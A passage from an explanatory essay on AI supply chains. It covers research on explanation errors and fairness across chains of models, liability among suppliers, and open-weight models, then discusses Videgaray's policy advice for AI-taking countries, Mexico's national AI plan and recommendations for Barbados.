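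The base model and the loan records are the tool's "parents", and the web text is a more distant "ancestor". The tool's maker usually knows the parents but may know little about earlier sources. If the loan records also contain material derived from the same web text, the graph has another arrow that the maker cannot see. The tool may then be overconfident about cases that appear in both sources, and its maker would not know to check.

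The graph also helps explain why blame is hard to assign. The authors compare an AI system to a blended soup, whose ingredients nobody can separate, unlike Lego bricks, which keep their shape. Different combinations of data and training can produce the same behaviour, so an investigator cannot always trace a bad decision to its source. Control is also spread out, because a supplier may make a change that no adjustment downstream can reverse. Some chains loop back on themselves. For example, a model's output may end up in the training data for its next version, which can make text more uniform.

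### Explanations that lose accuracy

The paper's first case study concerns a company that must explain a decision but has bought part of its system from others. The example is hiring, though a lender would face the same problem. A common method, LIME, slightly varies a person's details many times, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula shows which details mattered most in cases close to that person's.

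This can take hundreds or thousands of queries for each model, which becomes expensive when a supplier charges for every query. The authors therefore assume that each company explains only its own model and passes that explanation down the chain. The last company multiplies the explanations together, and their errors combine. For a chain of d models, with e₁ as the expected squared error of the final explanation and e_d as that of the first supplier's, they prove that

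e₁ ≤ C^(d−1) × e_d + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

C and K depend on the models and on how noisy each explanation is. If C is 2, a chain of five models can multiply the first supplier's error by 16, and the others' errors add to that. The formula gives an upper limit, which some chains reach. If C is below 1, the first supplier's error shrinks as it passes down the chain, so a long chain does not always produce a bad explanation.

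To test this, Hopkins and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial data with 12 features. They arranged the networks in chains of different lengths, with different numbers of suppliers per model. In each of 50 trials, they compared explanations for 100 cases, once with access to the whole system and once with only the suppliers' explanations. The two sets agreed less as chains grew longer or wider. Following the suppliers' version also tended to be a longer route to a different decision. For example, a refused borrower might work to raise their income when paying off a small debt would have been enough.

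The experiment used only 50 or 100 queries per explanation, so a more careful supplier could probably do better. The result also depends on the last company lacking affordable access to the models above it. A contract or a law could provide that access. Without it, the authors say, lawmakers who require explanations must either limit the length of the chain or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as the chain grows.

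### Choices that carry over

The second case study tests whether a base model's design still matters after another company adapts the model. The researchers used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The models had to identify the type of bird. The background stood in for a characteristic such as race, which should not affect the answer but is correlated with it. Water birds on water made up 40% of the pictures, and each of the other three combinations made up 20%.

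They began with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and trained base models to minimise

prediction error + α × unfairness

A larger α puts more weight on fairness. They varied α from 0 to 25.6 and repeated the base training 20 times. They then fine-tuned each base model on separate pictures, varying a new fairness penalty, and produced more than 10,000 models. They used three definitions of fairness, each requiring equal rates across the two backgrounds: positive answers, false positives, or both true and false positives.

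The stronger the fairness penalty in the base model, the more accuracy the adapted model had to give up for a given level of fairness. The base model's definition of fairness affected this trade-off more than the definition used in adapting it, and using the same definition at both stages brought no consistent benefit. Adapted models did not simply inherit fairness, because fine-tuning could undo it, though with worse results on other goals. The authors think many upstream choices, including doing nothing about fairness, would have similar effects, and they do not conclude that developers should ignore fairness.

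The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network, leaving the earlier layers fixed. A company that can retrain the whole model has more freedom, and results from bird pictures may not carry over to language models or lending. Still, the findings complicate Videgaray's preference for regulating outcomes. A fair base model does not guarantee a fair lending tool, so a regulator has good reason to test the finished product. But a company whose product fails the test may be unable to fix it without its supplier's help.

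### Who should be responsible

Hopkins, Struckman and two new co-authors wrote a follow-up paper without Videgaray, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes four ways to deal with harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating the victim, and preventing it in the first place. Liability law mostly provides compensation, and encourages prevention only if the company that pays is also able to prevent the harm. A credit union can compensate a rejected borrower, but it may have to wait for its supplier to correct the model.

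Lawyers have an established view that the "least-cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, should pay for it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply this idea to AI and consider upstream rules less precise. In the lending example, the firm that adapted the model is often the best candidate because it knows the purpose and has the loan records. But if the same fault appears in hundreds of products, correcting the base model once would probably be cheaper. The EU's AI Act divides duties among companies along the supply chain, and a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the original provider's duties.

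Researchers disagree about where the AI supply chain begins and ends. In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2026) find the term ambiguous and use it to cover everything from infrastructure to electronic waste. The 2025 graph covers only models and datasets, not computing. The wider definition includes countries that supply minerals or data workers, even if they build no models.

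In November 2026 Cen and five new co-authors published *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which maps the companies involved. They searched Google month by month for public documents about 36 developers of large models, then used a language model to extract the relationships described, such as supply, investment and ownership. The data cover more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers removed those that rarely appear.

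Regulators could use the map to find companies on which many others depend. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had warned of such dependence at the AI Policy Forum's 2022 summit, comparing an AI provider relied on by many financial technology firms to a stock exchange. But the map is most complete around the large developers where the search began, which may make them look more central than they are. It also omits private deals, and it lists relationships but not who bears the liability in each contract.

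### Open and closed models

How concentrated the market for base models becomes depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In April 2024 Videgaray leaned towards the view that very large closed models would keep an edge. They still have one, but it is small. *Three theses on AI value capture*, a 2026 essay in Silicon Continent, describes the gap between the leading AI companies and open-weight models as much smaller than the gap in internet search, where Google already had far more data than Microsoft by 2008.

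A small performance gap between open and closed models limits what the maker of a closed model can demand. A lender that dislikes its supplier's prices or terms can switch to an open model that is somewhat weaker but probably good enough for reading loan applications. It can also keep its own copy, which the developer cannot alter or withdraw. Switching still costs money if the lender has built its product around the old model. Open models also usually come with licences that disclaim liability, so a lender that switches may no longer have a supplier it could sue.

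The small gap also weakens the 2023 feedback-loop argument. According to the essay, AI developers are unlikely to gain an advantage like Google's where customers keep control of their own data, though coding may be an exception.

Competition among models does not remove concentration in the supply of cloud computing and chips. A company that downloads a model still needs computers to run it, and three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capability, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*. The supply of advanced chips will probably remain concentrated too, according to the Silicon Continent essay. The supply of open models is uncertain because it depends on a few developers, many of them Chinese, continuing to release their best work.

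## Advice to countries that use AI made elsewhere, from 2024

Countries that buy AI from abroad need some protection before anyone settles who is responsible for each part of the supply chain. In two 2024 talks, the April Princeton webinar and a November lecture in Barbados, Videgaray suggested what these countries could do. These are his latest known statements on the question, so they predate the export controls and national AI plans of 2026.

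Videgaray described the geopolitics of AI as a divide between makers and takers as well as a contest between the United States and China. Makers build base models, and takers use models that others have built. Most developing countries and many rich ones are takers. The label applies mainly to base models, so a taker may still have hundreds of companies adapting foreign models, and Videgaray saw takers' best opportunities in that work.

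### A product from four places

Videgaray gave the example of a developer in Costa Rica who builds a product on an American base model, using data from Europe and software tools from Asia. The computer that processes users' requests may be in yet another country.

If the product is a health adviser that gives a user dangerous advice, Costa Rica can fine the developer or ban the product, but it has no authority to inspect the American company's model. European law covers how companies collected the data, and the makers of the tools may have no office in Costa Rica. Each government can regulate only part of the product. A ban would mainly hurt the local developer, who has no control over how the model works.

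Many emerging economies have responded by trying to keep data and computing within their borders. Videgaray doubted that this was efficient, because of economies of scale. If Costa Rica, with about five million people, paid for a billion-dollar base model, it would spend $200 per resident, while a company with a billion users would need to recover only $1 from each. The country would then have to pay again for the next model or let its own fall behind.

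A national data centre costs much less than a national model, but it does not settle who is liable when a product causes harm. The Costa Rican developer could run the American model on a server in San José and still not know how the supplier trained it or who would pay for a mistake. Videgaray thought governments that focused on sovereignty were probably asking the wrong question. He wanted them to set clear liability rules and demand guarantees from the companies whose models reach their citizens, directly or inside a local product.

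Videgaray did not list the guarantees, but for the health adviser they might include test results in Costa Rican Spanish, notice before the supplier changes or withdraws the model, and help in tracing a fault. Liability rules would decide who compensates the patient. Costa Rica can enforce them most easily against the local developer, but if it holds only that developer liable, a small firm pays for faults in a model it cannot inspect and the supplier pays nothing. That is a good reason to demand guarantees for developers as well as the public, as Videgaray did.

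### Lesotho and Saint Lucia

An audience member at the webinar asked what a country like Lesotho would gain from spending more on AI regulation, and whether it should wait and copy whatever worked elsewhere. Videgaray replied that countries do not all need to regulate AI in the same way. He said a small country that adapts base models should regulate how they are adapted, and should ask what OpenAI or Anthropic guarantees to the country's developers and people. Markus' Academy's published summary of the talk lists regulating the application and customisation of models as the priority for emerging markets.

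Videgaray would not advise small Caribbean islands to write their own AI laws. His only explanation was that context matters, and that regulating AI in the United States is very different from regulating it in Saint Lucia. But there are fairly clear practical reasons. Saint Lucia, which has fewer than 200,000 people, would need specialists to draft and enforce an AI law, and the law would have little influence on how a Californian company designs its models. Videgaray thought such a country should study how it connects to the AI supply chain, what the suppliers' terms of service are and how it could enforce them. He thought ignoring AI was a bad strategy for any country, so he did not recommend waiting.

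Following this advice still requires some legislation. Suppliers write their own terms of service, often under foreign law, and usually limit their liability. To protect customers from those limits, Saint Lucia would need a consumer or contract law that overrides them. The advice makes most sense if an island amends its existing laws and leaves long statutes like the EU's to larger countries.

### The case for national capacity

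Guarantees are least useful in a crisis. In *México necesita una inteligencia artificial que pueda seguir funcionando*, Muñoz (2026) asks whether hospitals could still use their diagnostic systems and public service platforms would keep working if a trade dispute, a geopolitical crisis or a company's decision suddenly cut Mexico off from foreign AI services. Muñoz wants Mexico to invest in its own AI, infrastructure and talent so that essential services can continue, but does not propose closing the country's digital borders.

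Liability would not help much if a supplier's own government forbade it to serve Mexico. The supplier could not keep its promises, and contracts often excuse a company in that position. Even if the supplier had to pay, the money would arrive long after the hospital needed its system back. China's proposed export controls make this danger more concrete than it was when Videgaray spoke.

But Muñoz's argument can justify a much smaller project than a national base model. A hospital network could keep a copy of an open-weight model on computers in Mexico, test it regularly and switch to it in an emergency. The backup might be less capable than the usual system, but it would keep the most important services running. Economies of scale are a weak argument against a backup, because its purpose is to work when the cheaper service is unavailable.

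Others want more than a backup. In August 2024, between Videgaray's two talks, nine Mexican specialists called for a sovereign AI policy in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024). At a UN meeting in July 2026, Mexico's science minister, Rosaura Ruiz, warned that Latin America would be dependent if it did not develop its own capacity, according to Secihti's *México impulsa una IA con enfoque humanista, ético y orientado al desarrollo* (2026).

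Videgaray gave another reason for local work when he acknowledged that companies train the big base models mostly on English, and that other languages and cultures influence them less. He said developers can correct much of this afterwards, by fine-tuning a model or restricting the material it answers from. But if a developer gives a model Lesotho's health guidelines and the model reads Sesotho poorly, it may misunderstand both the guidelines and the patient. Correcting this would take a lot of good Sesotho text, which foreign companies have little commercial reason to collect. A government could pay to collect this text, for far less than the cost of a model, and offer it to every supplier.

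Small states may also be unable to enforce their demands. A court in Saint Lucia can order an American company to pay, but if the company has no assets on the island, the victim may have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. The company could also stop serving the island and lose very few customers. In 2023 Videgaray and his co-authors described businesses that cannot negotiate a supplier's terms, and a very small country is in much the same position.

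A government has more influence as a buyer, because it can refuse to sign a contract that lacks the guarantees it wants. Several governments using the same contract would have even more influence. Such contracts would protect public services better than they would protect private customers, who would still have to accept the standard terms.

### Mexico's national AI plan

Mexico's government has decided to build some capacity of its own. It presented a National AI Plan in April 2026, but the plan drew wide attention only in September. Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports that the government wants to avoid depending on foreign corporations for technology. It defines technological sovereignty as a collective ability to direct scientific innovation towards the public interest.

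Coatlicue, a supercomputer costing about 6 billion pesos, or a little over $300 million, is by far the largest expense in that account. The government has also spent $7 million on modernising a data centre in Aguascalientes and is preparing a second site in Tulancingo. A public training centre enrolled 10,000 students in its first intake, and a team of 100 specialists designs software for public use. The plan's ethical basis is *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026), a declaration that the science ministry (Secihti) and the digital agency (ATDT) issued in January. One of its principles is that a human must be responsible for every automated public decision.

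Coatlicue would cost about a third of what Videgaray expected a single leading base model to cost, so it is unlikely to turn Mexico into a maker of such models. Researchers could still use it to adapt and run models. The training and the software for public services are close to what he recommends, but none of the measures that Aristegui Noticias describes would set liability rules or require guarantees from foreign suppliers.

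In *México no puede comprar soberanía en IA* (El Economista, 2026), the columnist Jorge Alberto Hidalgo Toledo doubts that a supercomputer makes a country sovereign, and proposes judging sovereignty by how much freedom Mexico keeps when prices, suppliers, licences or geopolitical conditions change. A country can own its infrastructure and still depend on foreign processors, closed models and private cloud services. The training centre had certified 5,771 people, against a target of 25,000 for 2026, using material it developed with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Hidalgo Toledo asks what the graduates would still know if they lost access to those companies' platforms.

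Hidalgo Toledo prefers Douglas Lippoldt's idea of "managed interdependence", in which a middle-income country accepts that it will rely on others but keeps enough autonomy to negotiate. This is close to Videgaray's position, since both give up on self-sufficiency. It also better explains why a supplier would agree to guarantees, because a buyer with a workable alternative can threaten to leave. Some domestic capacity may therefore be necessary to get the terms Videgaray wants.

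The government may also struggle to carry out its plan. In September 2026 the Canadian research centre CIGI compared Mexico with nine other emerging economies, according to El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026).

| Measure | Mexico | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity (out of 100) | 35 | Brazil 88, India 96 |
| AI infrastructure (out of 100) | 52.1 | Brazil 65.5, India 63.3 |
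| Resilience (out of 100) | 32.2 | South Africa 40.8, Colombia 50.3 |
| Development and spread of AI (out of 100) | 34.1 | Colombia 35.3, Indonesia 44.1 |
| IMF preparedness (out of 1) | 0.532 | Thailand 0.536 |

Mexico came last on policy capacity, resilience, and development and spread. It came second on the International Monetary Fund's measure, which covers broader conditions such as digital infrastructure and the labour market. Mexican companies may therefore be readier to adopt AI than their government is to manage it. Resilience includes the ability to cope with interruptions, so the low score supports Muñoz's worry. The scores out of 100 come from a 2025 index and predate the plan. Policy capacity measures vision and commitment, so publishing the plan could raise Mexico's score before the plan produces any results.

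Salazar (2026), in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)*, finds Mexico's national AI plan well structured and realistic about the country's infrastructure, but notes that it is not a law and includes no means of implementation. The Hora Cero column *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) is harsher, calling the plan late and objecting that it doesn't schedule everything it promises. The columnist also calls it Mexico's first national AI strategy, overlooking the one from 2018.

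Mexico has passed reforms on specific AI issues but no general AI law. In February 2026 Ruiz Ruiz (2026), a senator from the governing party, proposed one in *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. Uribe (2026) reported in *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* that President Claudia Sheinbaum called in September for a debate among experts and citizens and opposed a ban on AI. On 3 December she said that Mexico could not fall behind on regulation, according to Castillo Vázquez (2026) in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*. The debate could still come to include liability for foreign suppliers.

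### Nine recommendations for Barbados

On 25 November 2024 Videgaray gave a lecture in Barbados, at the invitation of its central bank, and ended with nine recommendations. *The Future of AI Policy*, from the central bank, sets them out with his explanations. They do not include a national AI law, which fits his advice to small islands. More surprisingly, they also do not include supplier guarantees or liability rules, which were his priorities in April.

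Several recommendations concern making decisions without knowing how AI will develop. Videgaray noted that some experts expected little progress over the next decade while others expected superhuman AI within a few years, so he advised Barbados to prepare early and keep its options open. Progress since then has made the slow forecast untenable. He also wanted the government to face trade-offs openly and decide in advance how to settle them. He recommended talking to other countries with the same problems, though his slides prioritized exchanging information and did not mention joint bargaining with suppliers.

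Keeping options open is also a reason to build some national capacity, since a country that relies entirely on one foreign supplier has little choice if the terms change. But if a government buys a large computer too early, the equipment may be out of date before the government knows what it needs.

Other recommendations concern the government's own ability to use AI. Ministers and senior officials should understand the technology themselves and not leave it to their IT staff. Departments should keep experimenting to find out what AI can and cannot do, and should store and clean their data properly. Videgaray thought that Barbados, which depends heavily on tourism, could use data about the industry to become more competitive.

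He also wanted new rules for buying AI. Governments often ask a supplier to prove that customers have used its product for years, which is impossible if the technology is six months old. But a track record is one of the few protections for a buyer that cannot test a product itself. Videgaray's own young company, Brain Co., could also gain if governments dropped this requirement. A small country could buy new technology and still protect itself by starting with a short trial, and paying for a full system only if the supplier meets agreed targets and accepts liability for failures.

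The other two recommendations were to prepare for disruption to jobs and to act immediately on cybersecurity, because AI makes attackers more effective.

Videgaray was optimistic about what Barbados could build. In his slides, he describes smaller, specialised AI products as increasingly easy and cheap to make, and predicts an explosion of them in start-ups, companies and even governments. Nation News (2025) reported that Nurse, a speaker from Trinidad and Tobago, told small businesses in Barbados in 2025 that the Caribbean should produce AI-driven innovation as well as consume digital content. Nurse put the digital transformation budget at about US$44 million in Trinidad and Tobago and about $30 million in Barbados, and called these budgets woefully inadequate. Budgets of this size could pay for useful applications but are far too small for a base model.

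### Building permits and other public services

Videgaray's main example of AI in government was the construction permit, a case he said he was close to. An applicant might submit drawings, proof of ownership and safety certificates. Software could check for missing documents, compare the drawings with the building code and send doubtful cases to an official. It could also record each step, making it easier to catch officials who delayed applications to extract bribes. He saw similar possibilities in taxation, benefits and driving licences.

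Videgaray expected the hard part to be changing how offices work, which takes investment and a government willing to experiment. Automation also shifts some power to whoever sets the rules for approving applications or sending them for review. If the software approves an unsafe building, the government needs to know who is responsible, just as the Costa Rican developer does.

Mexico has started with a safer task than issuing building permits, where a mistake could lead to deaths. Its Ventanilla 24/7 service uses language models to interpret everyday questions and help people find the right federal procedure, so a wrong answer may waste someone's time.

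### Jobs, growth and scarce specialists

Videgaray told the Barbados audience that AI would certainly disrupt work, but that how severely and how quickly was uncertain. He recommended retraining and asked the government to consider income transfers for affected workers. In the Princeton webinar he had called jobs the most important economic issue in AI.

Videgaray called AI "in many ways, a global equalizer" in his Barbados slides. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, was more worried about the gap between countries in *AI Lifting All Boats*, a 2025 World Economic Forum discussion in Davos. She said that AI would affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, for better or worse, compared with 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Lower exposure means fewer jobs at risk, but also fewer that AI can make more productive. She estimated a gap of about 50% between advanced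 and low-income economies in turning AI into growth.

The figures for Latin America are also modest. Rovira (2026), using data from the UN's economic commission for the region, associates a 1% increase in AI spending with 0.036% more GDP. Part of that link may exist because growing economies can afford more AI. Rovira puts AI's annual effect at more than $5 billion in both Brazil and Mexico, well under 1% of either economy. Rovira classes 2% to 7% of the region's workers as highly exposed to AI, a narrower category than Georgieva's. The region's labour productivity is about a third of the OECD average, and Rovira expects AI to deepen inequalities unless governments act.

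These estimates are consistent with Videgaray's claim that AI adds most where specialists are scarce, because his claim is about the value of each use. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, an AI tool 75%, and a health worker without specialist training 40%. Replacing the doctor with the tool would make patients worse off. Where there is no doctor, the tool would raise the health worker's rate of correct diagnoses by 35 percentage points. But the effect on a whole country also depends on how many clinics have electricity, an internet connection and the means to treat what the tool finds.
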